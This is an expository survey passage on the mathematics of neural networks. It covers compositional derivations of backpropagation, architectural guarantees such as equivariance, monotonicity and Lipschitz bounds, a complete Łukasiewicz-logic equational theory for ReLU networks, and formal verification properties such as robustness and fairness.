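D(g ∘ f)(x) = Dg(f(x)) ∘ Df(x).

The derivative of a composition is a composition of derivatives, D(g ∘ f)(x) = Dg(f(x)) ∘ Df(x). The right side contains f(x), so D(g ∘ f) cannot be computed from Dg and Df alone. As with the average and the softmax sum, the solution is to keep more information. Elliott pairs the value with the derivative, D⁺f(x) = (f(x), Df(x)). If D⁺f(x) = (y, A) and D⁺g(y) = (z, B), then D⁺(g ∘ f)(x) = (z, B ∘ A), and nothing has to be computed twice.

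Two more laws complete the basic set: a linear function is its own derivative at every point, and the derivative of two functions applied in parallel is their derivatives applied in parallel. No program can differentiate arbitrary code, but a program built from these laws and functions with known derivatives satisfies the specification of D⁺ by construction. Elliott wrote a plugin that lets the Haskell compiler apply this method to ordinary Haskell functions.

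### Backpropagation

The derivative of a network's loss is a composition Aₖ ∘ … ∘ A₁, with one linear map for each layer. Composition is associative, so we can compute it starting from either end. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that in Elliott's account the two standard methods of automatic differentiation, forward mode and reverse mode, differ only in which end they start from.

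The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. Suppose every layer takes in 1,000 numbers and outputs 1,000, except the last, which outputs a single number, the loss. If we start from the input end, most steps multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. If we start from the loss end, each step multiplies one row of 1,000 numbers by a matrix, which takes a million.

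To work from the loss end without writing out matrices, we need each derivative in a form that runs backwards. The adjoint of a linear map A is the linear map A* for which

A(v) · w = v · A*(w) for all v and w,

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If A is a matrix, A* is its transpose. Adjoints reverse composition, because B(A(v)) · w = A(v) · B*(w) = v · A*(B*(w)). Backpropagation now follows in two steps:

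```
(D(g ∘ f)(x))*
  =   { chain rule }
(Dg(f(x)) ∘ Df(x))*
  =   { adjoints reverse composition }
(Df(x))* ∘ (Dg(f(x)))*
```

The program first runs forwards and records values such as f(x). It then applies the adjoints, starting with the last layer's. The loss is a single number, so the backward run starts from 1 and ends with the gradient.

The weights require one more rule, because a layer multiplies its weights W by its input x and both can vary. *Combinatory Adjoints and Differentiation* (Elsman, Henglein and colleagues, 2022) gives a product rule for every operation that is linear in each of its two arguments. By this rule, small changes dW and dx change Wx by dW x + W dx. The adjoint of this map turns a list e arriving from the next layer into e xᵀ for the weights and Wᵀe for the input.

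Consider a network with two layers, W₂ρ(W₁x), no biases, and the loss ½(y − t)² for output y and target t. Let W₁ have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), let W₂ = (2, 5), and take the input x = (1, 2) with target 5. Going forwards, W₁x = (3, −1), the ReLUs turn this into (3, 0), the output is 6 and the loss is ½. Going backwards:

- The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 6 − 5 = 1.
- The last layer's weights get the gradient 1·(3, 0) = (3, 0), and the layer passes back W₂ᵀ·1 = (2, 5).
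- The first ReLU has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, so (2, 5) becomes (2, 0).
- The first layer's weights get a gradient with the rows 2·(1, 2) = (2, 4) and 0·(1, 2) = (0, 0).

As a check, raising the top left weight of W₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output to 6.02 and the loss to 0.5202, which gives a slope of about 2, as calculated.

Elsman and colleagues keep derivatives and adjoints as formulas, which a compiler can simplify before running them. This can save a lot of computation. For f(x) = b sin(a · x), where a and b are lists of 1,000 numbers, the matrix of slopes has a million entries. The formula v ↦ b cos(a · x)(a · v) describes the same linear map, and applying it takes about 2,000 multiplications once cos(a · x) is known.

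### Does training compose too?

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) describes how to join an algorithm that learns functions from A to B with one that learns functions from B to C, so that together they learn functions from A to C. The training examples pair an input in A with a target in C, so they give the first algorithm no targets in B. Each algorithm therefore has a request function, which calculates an input that would have suited the target better. This input becomes the target for the algorithm before it.

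In the example above, the last layer received (3, 0) and passed back (2, 5). With squared error, its request is (3, 0) − (2, 5) = (1, −5). If we train the first layer alone on the target (1, −5), its error is (3, 0) − (1, −5) = (2, 5), so its weights change exactly as they did in the joint calculation.

The main theorem of Fong and colleagues generalises this. Composing two differentiable functions and then applying gradient descent gives the same learning algorithm as applying gradient descent to each and then composing the results. The theorem assumes one fixed step size throughout and an error function for which, at any given output, each possible slope corresponds to exactly one target. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not, because its slope depends only on whether the output was too high or too low. Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any differentiable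 functions, not just conventional layers.

### Proofs about code that differentiates

A real network is rarely a plain chain, since one value often feeds several later operations. Copying, x ↦ (x, x), is linear, and its adjoint is addition, because (x, x) · (a, b) = x · (a + b). Backpropagation therefore has to add the gradients from every operation that uses a value. An implementation that overwrites one of these gradients with another still runs, but computes the wrong result.

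The backpropagation theorem of George and colleagues covers such graphs. For a graph G, an input x and a list s at the output,

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))* s.

The shapes in the graph must match, and each operation's backward rule must be the adjoint of its derivative. The proof combines these local facts along the graph, so a programmer who adds an operation has to prove only that its backward rule is correct. The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic.

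*Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows* (Sanada, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language in which a program describes a network as a sequence of named layers with no fixed behaviour. A separate piece of code, the reverse handler, specifies what each layer does in the forward and backward passes. Sanada and colleagues prove that every step of execution preserves the program's mathematical meaning, and that a program whose meaning is a plain value will finish and return that value. They also show, for an example two-layer network, that running it with the standard handler updates the weights by exactly one step of gradient descent.

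These proofs do not guarantee that the backward pass computes a derivative, because the programmer can choose something else, sometimes for good reason. For example, engineers round numbers inside a network to save memory, but rounding has slope 0 almost everywhere, so no useful gradient gets through. A common trick, the straight-through estimator, rounds in the forward pass and computes the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. Sanada and colleagues can express this in their language, but the theorem of George and colleagues does not apply to it, because the local rule for rounding is deliberately not the derivative.

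For simplicity, the language leaves out conditionals and recursion. A doctoral thesis, *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation, PhD Thesis (Introduction and Conclusion)* (2026), examines whether correctness proofs for both modes can extend to languages with recursion and programs that may never finish.

### ReLU at zero

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at 0. Software has to return some value for the derivative there, so it uses a fixed number c, usually 0.

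No value c for the derivative of ρ(x) = max(0, x) at 0 makes backpropagation correct for every program. The function ρ(x) − ρ(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation at 0 gives 2c, which is correct only if c = ½. Replacing ρ(x) with ρ(ρ(x)) leaves the function unchanged, but backpropagation at 0 then gives c² + c, which is ¾ when c = ½. Two programs that agree on every input can therefore produce different gradients. A compiler that rewrites one into the other preserves the network's output but may change how it trains.

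Elsman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every basic function is smooth wherever it is defined, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks. Sanada and colleagues use partial functions, which may be undefined at some inputs, to handle operations such as the maximum, which has no derivative where its arguments tie. George and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a single input, under explicit side conditions.

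This is enough to prove that backpropagation is correct for the tent function T from the first section, whose ReLUs receive z and 2z − 1, at every z except 0 and ½. In deeper networks, a ReLU can receive 0 over a whole region, as the outer ReLU in ρ(ρ(x)) does for every negative x. Backpropagation is still correct there, but only because the inner slope is 0, which cancels the contribution of c.

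### Attention and the order of words

Some architectures have properties that no amount of training can remove. Take self-attention without a mask or any information about position. Its input X has one row per word, and it computes Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V from three tables of weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, so that PX contains the rows of X in a different order. Replacing X with PX replaces Q with PQ, because (PX)W = P(XW), and likewise for K and V. Then:

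```
Attn(PX)
  =   { definition of attention }
softmax(PQ(PK)ᵀ/√d) PV
  =   { transpose reverses products }
softmax(P(QKᵀ/√d)Pᵀ) PV
  =   { softmax commutes with reordering rows and columns }
P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) PᵀPV
  =   { PᵀP = I, since Pᵀ undoes the reordering }
P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V
  =   { definition of attention }
P Attn(X)
```

The third step holds because softmax acts on each row separately and the sum of the exponentials in a row does not depend on their order. A function that commutes with reordering in this way is called permutation equivariant.

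Compositions of equivariant functions are equivariant, and so is any layer that applies the same function to every word separately. A stack of equivariant layers therefore computes the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", whatever its weights, so it cannot represent who bit whom. Designers of language models avoid this by adding information about position to the input or by masking out later words. The proof fails with such a mask because the mask depends on position and stays the same when the words are reordered.

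### Monotone networks

A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. An affine map with non-negative weights is monotone, since W(x + v) + b = (Wx + b) + Wv, and Wv has no negative entries if v has none. ReLU is monotone, and so is any composition of monotone functions. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore monotone whatever those weights are. To keep the weights non-negative during training, a programmer can store arbitrary numbers θ and use exp(θ) as the weights. If the score should fall as some input rises, the programmer can negate that input.

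This construction also rules out some monotone functions. Non-negative weights and ReLUs can only produce convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. The function min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off, is monotone but not convex. Suppose such a network g stays within ε of min(x, 1) at 0, 1 and 2. Then g(1) is at least 1 − ε. By convexity, g(1) is also at most the average of g(0) and g(2), which is at most ½ + ε. So ε is at least ¼, however large the network is. Adding the activation min(x, 0), which is monotone but bends downwards, lets the network represent this function exactly, because min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

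### Lipschitz bounds

A function f is K-Lipschitz if the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than K times the distance between x and y. If f is K-Lipschitz and g is M-Lipschitz, then g ∘ f is MK-Lipschitz. An affine map stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, the norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches them. Multiplying the norms of all the layers therefore gives a bound for the whole network:

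K ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖.

If each layer divides its weights by their norm whenever that norm exceeds 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz for every setting of the weights. A change in the input then never causes a larger change in the output, which helps guarantee robustness.

The bound can be very loose. T has norms √5 and √8, whose product is about 6.3, but its slope is never steeper than 2. The directions one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most. If each of ten layers doubles the bound unnecessarily, the final bound is about a thousand times too large. Forcing the product down to 1 may therefore produce a network whose slopes are far below 1 and which cannot fit the data well.

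Standard attention has no such bound unless something limits the size of its inputs. For example, if two positions hold the numbers 0 and x, and the queries, keys and values all equal these numbers, then the output at the first position is x/2, and its slope with respect to the first number is ½ + x²/4. The slope is 25.5 at x = 10 and grows without limit as x increases.

### Constraints as equations

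We can also treat the permutation law as an equation and solve for the weights. Suppose a linear layer with n inputs and n outputs must satisfy WP = PW for every permutation P. Then Wᵢⱼ cannot change when we renumber the inputs and outputs in the same way. Some renumbering takes any diagonal entry to any other, and any off-diagonal entry to any other, so W has one number a along its diagonal and one number b everywhere else. For n = 100, the equation reduces 10,000 weights to 2. If we require WP = PW only for shifts that wrap around at the end, Wᵢⱼ depends only on i − j, and the layer is a convolution.

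Categorical deep learning extends this idea with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition. In a 2024 position paper, Bruno Gavranović and colleagues argued that it provides an algebraic theory of all architectures. Their constraints still require a network to be a homomorphism, but the structure it preserves can be that of a list or a tree as well as a group of symmetries. For instance, a recurrent network satisfies the equations of a fold over a list, much as Nguyen and Wu's networks satisfied those of a fold over layers.

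The main evidence for the claim is that the theory recovers known designs, including convolutions and recurrent networks. This supports it as a common language for describing architectures. But a framework that can describe every architecture does not show which one to use, so the designer still has to choose the equation.

There is also no single accepted framework yet. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that theories based on lenses, which pair a forward function with a backward one, do not subsume Elliott's account of differentiation, because that account is about programming. Sanada and colleagues report that the usual categorical axioms for reverse derivatives cannot by themselves express the straight-through estimator.

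The work so far is useful but narrower than the claim. It includes Elliott's compiler plugin, the diagrams from which Abbott and Zardini derived streaming attention, and a language by Sanada and colleagues. Their language can express residual networks, convolutional networks and the U-nets used to process images, but they leave recurrent networks to future work. None of this shows that category theory leads to better networks than designers find without it.

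### Correct gradients, wrong functions

A correct gradient does not guarantee that the next training step will reduce the loss. In the two-layer example, a step of size 0.01 along the gradient lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.25, but a step of size 0.1 overshoots the target and raises the loss to 1.28. Fong and colleagues also note that an update does not always bring the output closer to its target, and their definition of a learning algorithm does not require it to. Even a loss of zero measures only the fit to the examples and targets that people supplied, and the theorems about backpropagation still hold if someone has shuffled all the labels.

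An architectural guarantee, by contrast, restricts the learned function, which does harm when the restriction doesn't match the task. A digit classifier that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. If the benefit of a drug rises with the dose and then falls, as T does, no monotone network can model it well. Such a network g must satisfy g(½) ≤ g(1), but T(½) = 1 and T(1) = 0, so g is wrong by at least ½ at one of these doses, and its largest error is no smaller than that of a network that always outputs ½.

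## A complete set of equations for ReLU networks

A set of rewrite rules may not be enough to turn one network into another that computes the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei proved in 2026 that a short list of equations is enough for ReLU networks. Under certain conditions, two networks compute the same function exactly when one can be turned into the other using the axioms of a many-valued logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s.

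### A logic with values between 0 and 1

Ordinary logic has two truth values, 0 for false and 1 for true. Łukasiewicz logic also allows every number in between, and it has three operations:

- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- ¬x = 1 − x

On 0 and 1, these are the usual "or", "and" and "not". They also apply to values in between, where, for example, ½ ⊕ ½ = 1 but ½ ⊙ ½ = 0. Each operation is also a small ReLU network, since x ⊙ y = ρ(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − ρ(1 − x − y), while ¬x needs no ReLU.

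The main axioms are:

```
x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x                    (commutativity)
x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z        (associativity)
x ⊕ 0 = x
x ⊕ 1 = 1
x ⊕ ¬x = 1
¬¬x = x                          (double negation)
¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y               (De Morgan)
(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x      (exchange)
```

Swapping ⊕ with ⊙ and 0 with 1 gives a second version of each law, such as x ⊙ ¬x = 0. Since x ⊙ ¬y is max(0, x − y), the left side of the exchange law is max(x, y) and the right side is max(y, x). Structures that satisfy all these laws are called MV algebras, for "many-valued".

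Some laws of Boolean algebra are missing because they fail for values between 0 and 1. One is x ⊕ x = x, which is false when x is ½. Adding it would give us Boolean algebra again. Another is the distributive law. When all three variables are ½, x ⊙ (y ⊕ z) is ½, but (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (x ⊙ z) is 0.

### Two short proofs

The tent function from the first section has the formula

T(z) = (z ⊕ z) ⊙ ¬(z ⊙ z).

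When z is at most ½, z ⊕ z is 2z and z ⊙ z is 0, so the formula gives 2z ⊙ 1 = 2z. When z is greater than ½, it gives 1 ⊙ (2 − 2z) = 2 − 2z.

The graph of T is symmetric about ½, which means that T(1 − z) = T(z). Since 1 − z is ¬z, we can prove this by calculation:

```
T(¬z)
  =   { formula for T }
(¬z ⊕ ¬z) ⊙ ¬(¬z ⊙ ¬z)
  =   { De Morgan, both versions }
¬(z ⊙ z) ⊙ ¬¬(z ⊕ z)
  =   { double negation }
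¬(z ⊙ z) ⊙ (z ⊕ z)
  =   { commutativity of ⊙ }
(z ⊕ z) ⊙ ¬(z ⊙ z)
  =   { formula for T }
T(z)
```

The proof covers every z between 0 and 1 without evaluating T at any of them or splitting the range into cases.

The same kind of calculation can remove part of a network. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example of a network with two inputs whose first layer computes ρ(x + y − 1), ρ(y − x) and ρ(x − y), which are x ⊙ y, ¬x ⊙ y and x ⊙ ¬y. It combines the last two with ⊙ and adds the result to the first with ⊕:

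```
(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))
  =   { ⊙ is commutative and associative }
(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y))
  =   { x ⊙ ¬x = 0, twice }
(x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0)
  =   { x ⊙ 0 = 0 }
(x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0
  =   { x ⊕ 0 = x }
x ⊙ y
```

A single neuron, ρ(x + y − 1), can therefore replace the whole network. The deleted branch was always zero because one of its neurons is positive only when y > x and the other only when x > y. The derivation proves that the outputs stay exactly the same, whereas engineers usually prune a network by removing neurons that seem to contribute little, which changes its outputs slightly.

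### Laws that reach across layers

Reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) into ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), because they never change the number of layers. Neither do laws that replace one neuron with several, such as

ρ(2x) = ρ(2x − 1) − ρ(1 − 2x) + ρ(−2x) + 1.

For inputs between 0 and 1, though, the equation ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) is less impressive than it looks. The number 1 − x is never negative there, so the inner ReLU does nothing, and ρ(x − 1) is always 0. Both sides are simply x. Zhang and Bölcskei call such an equation pseudo-deep. To get a real difference in depth, we can let x range from −1 to 2 and substitute x = 3t − 1, so that t again lies between 0 and 1:

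ρ(1 − ρ(2 − 3t)) = ρ(3t − 1) − ρ(3t − 2).

Now every ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, and the theorem guarantees that the axioms connect the two sides.

The axioms can do this because some of them are equations between deep networks. Written with ReLUs, associativity of ⊙ says that

ρ(x + ρ(y + z − 1) − 1) = ρ(ρ(x + y − 1) + z − 1).

This law alone is enough to prove that ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1) equals ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2) for x between 0 and 1. The first network has two neurons in its first layer and the second has one, but both formulas are six copies of x joined by ⊙, with different brackets. The exchange law is also deep, whereas commutativity only reorders neurons and most of the remaining laws delete parts that do nothing.

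Networks with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, have far fewer symmetries than ReLU networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei showed in 2021 that all the symmetries of tanh networks come from the identity tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), which lets us flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. These symmetries all act within one layer. If a tanh network has one hidden layer of three neurons, none of them redundant, we can order the neurons in 3! ways and choose their signs in 2³ ways, which gives only 3! · 2³ = 48 equivalent versions of the same size. A ReLU network with real weights has infinitely many, because we can rescale each neuron by any positive number.

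### From network to formula and back

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from the box [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] has a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. T has a formula because its pieces are 2z and 2 − 2z, but z/2 has none because its coefficient is 1/2. The theorem links networks to logic because ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and outputs between 0 and 1, compute exactly the same class of functions.

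McNaughton's theorem says that a formula exists, but we also need to get it from the network. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives an algorithm. It first replaces each ReLU with clipped neurons, which compute σ(t) = max(0, min(1, t)). If t never exceeds 1, then ρ(t) = σ(t), and if t never exceeds 2, then ρ(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1). For the tent function, rescaling the first neuron gives T(z) = ρ(2z) − 2ρ(2z − 1), and clipping turns this into

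σ(2z) + σ(2z − 1) − 2σ(2z − 1) = σ(2z) − σ(2z − 1).

The algorithm then reduces the weights of each clipped neuron one unit at a time with the rule

σ(g + x) = (σ(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

To see why, suppose first that g lies between 0 and 1. Then σ(g + 1) is 1, and the right side is g ⊕ x = min(1, g + x). If g lies between −1 and 0, then σ(g) is 0, and the right side is x ⊙ (g + 1) = max(0, g + x). Both sides are 0 if g is below −1, and 1 if g is above 1.

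Applying the rule to the neurons of T gives σ(2z) = z ⊕ z and σ(2z − 1) = (0 ⊕ z) ⊙ z = z ⊙ z. The output neuron σ(u − v) becomes u ⊙ ¬v. Substituting the first two formulas for u and v gives (z ⊕ z) ⊙ ¬(z ⊙ z), which is the formula we started with.

Substitution loses information about the network, though. The two networks with six copies of x differ in width, but their formulas show only a difference in brackets. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop before substituting. They keep a graph with the same layers as the clipped network and one formula at each node. Their proof has three steps:

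1. Extract such a graph from each network.
2. Derive one graph from the other with the axioms.
3. Construct a network from the resulting graph by reading the weights and bias of each neuron off its formula.

The second step uses C. C. Chang's theorem, from the late 1950s, that finitely many uses of the axioms can turn any formula into any other with the same values on [0, 1]ⁿ. The theorem is about single formulas, so the proof also needs operations that merge two layers into one by substitution or split one layer into two.

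For example, ρ(x − y) + y and ρ(y − x) + x both compute max(x, y). These are the two sides of the exchange law, but each is spread over two layers of the graph. To turn one into the other, we merge the layers, apply the law, and split the result again. Before the split, one node holds a formula for max(x, y), which no single clipped neuron can compute because the function rises in two different directions. A derivation from one network to another can therefore pass through graphs that do not correspond to any network.

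### Conditions of the theorem

Both networks must be non-degenerate, meaning that every hidden neuron is positive for some input in the box and zero for another, no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of the previous layer, and every neuron has at least one non-zero outgoing weight. These conditions exclude superfluous parts, such as neurons that always output zero, and ensure that extraction followed by construction returns exactly the original network. The pruning example does not meet them because its deleted branch is always zero, but its derivation is still valid because the axioms never change the function a network computes.

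The inputs must lie in a bounded box, and the network must have a single output. The box need not be [0, 1]ⁿ if the weights can be any real numbers, because we can then rescale the inputs and the output to lie between 0 and 1 and absorb the rescaling into the first and last layers. Networks that agree on the box may differ outside it.

Non-integer weights require more operations. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add division by each whole number n, with axioms such as the rule that n copies of x/n, joined by ⊕, equal x. For real weights, they add multiplication by each r between 0 and 1. One of the new axioms, written with ReLUs, is r·ρ(x − y) = ρ(r(x − y)), the familiar law for rescaling a neuron.

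If the inputs come from the finite grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, more networks count as equal, because two networks can agree at every grid point and differ in between. Proving them equal requires extra axioms. With k = 1, the only inputs are 0 and 1, and the extra axiom is x ⊕ x = x, so the theorem reduces to the one for Boolean algebra. With k = 2ᵇ, the grid contains the inputs that a machine can represent with b binary digits after the point.

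### Finding a derivation

The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. For Boolean formulas, we can find one using a fixed set of rewrite rules that turns every formula into a standard form determined by its truth table. Two equivalent formulas reach the same standard form, apart from the order of its terms, so we can get from one formula to the other by following the first derivation forwards and the second backwards. The standard form can have 2ⁿ terms for n variables, but the procedure always stops.

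No such set of rules is known for Łukasiewicz formulas with values in the whole range from 0 to 1, and Zhang and Bölcskei leave this as an open problem. The remaining option is to list all derivations from the first formula until the second one appears. This search eventually succeeds if the formulas are equivalent, but never ends if they are not.

We can decide whether two formulas are equivalent without finding a derivation, by comparing their linear pieces. But work by the logician Daniele Mundici in the 1980s implies that the problem is coNP-complete, or as hard as checking whether a Boolean formula is true for every assignment of its variables. A single input where two formulas differ proves that they aren't equivalent, but there may be no short proof that they are. A computer can check each step of a derivation quickly, so if every true equation had a derivation of length at most polynomial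 in the size of the formulas, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Some equations about small networks therefore probably have only very long derivations. Verifying a single trained network is hard for a similar reason, which a later section explains.

The calculus also needs some verification software. Constructing a network from an arbitrary graph of neuron formulas requires knowing whether the value reaching the output always stays between 0 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei leave this check to branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds the output in each.

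### The size of the formulas

Formulas can also become too long to write down. Zhang and Bölcskei measure a formula's length by counting every occurrence of a variable. If the absolute values of a clipped neuron's integer weights add up to m, their algorithm produces a formula of length at most 2ᵐ − 1, because each use of the rule creates two smaller problems. By the same reasoning, a neuron with real weights between −1 and 1 and 64 inputs, enough for an 8 × 8 image of a digit, could require a formula of length 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

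The length of the extracted formula depends heavily on the network's architecture. Composing T with itself s times gives a zigzag with 2ˢ straight pieces. The formula extracted from the deep network that applies T repeatedly has length 4ˢ, which is 1,048,576 for s = 10. For a network that computes the same zigzag with a single hidden layer, the length grows double-exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. Keeping a formula at each node avoids most of this growth for the deep network. Each copy of T needs three formulas of length 2, so ten copies need a total length of 60.

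Non-integer weights can be even worse. The method for rational weights splits a neuron into s neurons, where s is the least common multiple of the denominators. A 32-bit number close to 0.1 can have a denominator of 2²⁷, so one neuron could become about 134 million. The method for real weights avoids this by removing a weight of up to 1 in a single step.

Zhang and Bölcskei tested the extraction algorithm on zigzags and on networks built from randomly generated formulas, with 500 trials for each length from 4 to 14. Starting from deep networks, it returned formulas almost as short as the originals. Because these networks were built from formulas, the results are little evidence of how the algorithm would perform on trained networks. The 2026 paper on equivalence contains no experiments. Neither paper applies the method to a trained network, although the authors have published code that accepts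 real weights.

### Formulas from trained networks

The closest evidence comes from networks trained to be readable. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses clipped neurons and pushes their weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training. A neuron with these weights and a suitable bias computes a plain chain of ⊕ or ⊙, with ¬ in front of some inputs, so the formula can be read directly from the network. If a neuron does not have this form, the procedure substitutes the closest formula it can find, and the result is no longer exact.

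Leandro tested three ways of training these networks on six small datasets. One method made all the weights integers in every run. The extracted formulas are short, including a rule with five variables for diagnosing heart disease. On MONK-3, an artificial dataset about robots, the extracted formula is

¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour),

which classifies 97.2 per cent of cases correctly. By De Morgan's law, it says that neither of the two features is present.

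Leandro describes this as the true rule behind the data, but it is only part of that rule. In MONK-3, a robot is positive if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it wears a green jacket and holds a sword. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 satisfy only the second condition, which accounts for the missing 2.8 per cent. The network's mistake is easy to see in this case because the formula shows exactly what the network computes.

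### Equations between diagrams

Boisseau and Piedeleu (2021) give a different complete set of equations in *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra*. They work with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for operations and wires carry numbers between them. A diagram describes a relation, meaning a set of allowed combinations of values, without fixing which values are inputs and which are outputs. For example, ReLU is the set of pairs (x, y) on two half-lines, y = 0 for x ≤ 0 and y = x for x ≥ 0.

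Their system covers every relation made of finitely many pieces, each defined by linear inequalities. They start from an existing complete system for single pieces, add unions, and prove that with one further axiom, any two diagrams that describe the same relation can be turned into each other. The function of any ReLU network is such a relation, so the system already covers equivalence between ReLU networks. It allows any real weights and any number of outputs, and it needs neither a bounded box nor a condition on superfluous neurons. Zhang and Bölcskei add a calculus whose formulas preserve the layers and neurons of a network, so a derivation ends with a network.

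Relations can also express properties of a single network. If N is the relation a network computes on some set of inputs and S is the set of input-output pairs we consider acceptable, then N ∪ S = S means that the network behaves acceptably on all those inputs. For T, we could let S contain all pairs with an input between 0 and 1 and an output of at most 1.

Boisseau and Piedeleu apply their system to electronic circuits with ideal diodes and transistors, but acknowledge that large diagrams can be prohibitive in practice. Unions are one reason, because a ReLU is a union of two diagrams, and combining two unions means combining every diagram in one with every diagram in the other. A network with 30 ReLUs therefore expands into up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) diagrams before any simplification.

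## Writing down the property to be proved

To prove something about one trained network, someone must first choose a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and the theorem is only as useful as that choice. Some properties can be written in one line, while others compare two runs of a network or describe many steps in a row. A few of the properties people care about most have no agreed formula.

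### One run of one network

Most verification work is about local robustness. Let f be a classifier that gives each class i a score fᵢ(x), and let x₀ be an input that it assigns to class c. Then f is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

The theorems of George and colleagues about 318 digit images have this form, with ε = 0.02.

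The formula for local robustness refers only to the network's own answer, which may be wrong. A network that answers "7" to every image is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which it is proved robust.

Other properties come from the network's task. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large lookup table. Each network receives the distance ρ to another aircraft, the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to our own, and the two speeds. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. Under the third, the advice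 must not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards us:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_other ≥ 960,
then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still warn far too late or recommend the wrong turn.

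In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how thirteen tools performed on a common set of queries. In 186 of the queries, an ACAS Xu network is paired with one of the ten properties. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. A refutation shows that the network violates the property, and an engineer then has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

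### Two runs, or two networks

We saw how to build networks that are monotone for every setting of the weights. We can also ask whether an ordinary trained network happens to be monotone:

for all x and y, if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i, then f(x) ≤ f(y).

Some properties compare two runs of a network. For example, if a network estimates how many rows a database search will return, widening the search should never lower the estimate. A counterexample to this property consists of two inputs and their outputs, so no single run can violate it. The competition includes queries that check this property.

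Individual fairness also compares two runs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a system should treat similar people similarly. A simple version for a loan classifier requires f to make the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. This rules out direct use of the attribute, but a network can satisfy the property and still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate closely with ethnicity.

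Global robustness extends local robustness to all inputs by requiring any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. A continuous network that assigns two different classes to a connected set of inputs cannot meet this requirement, because inputs just either side of the boundary between the classes get different answers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines robustness using the network's confidence, the softmax value of the winning class. Under an earlier definition, no small change may alter a high-confidence answer. The paper's weaker definition requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both.

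For example, suppose a network with one input z gives class A the score 10z and class B the score 5, and take ε = 0.1 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. At z = 0.59 the network chooses A with confidence 0.71, and at z = 0.49 it chooses B with confidence 0.52. This pair violates the earlier definition. The weaker definition holds, because the network chooses A confidently only when z is above 0.58 and B confidently only when z is below 0.42, so inputs with different confident answers are always more than 0.1 apart. The weaker definition makes sense if someone checks the low-confidence answers by hand. Athavale and colleagues verified it for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, whereas the previous best method reached about 15.

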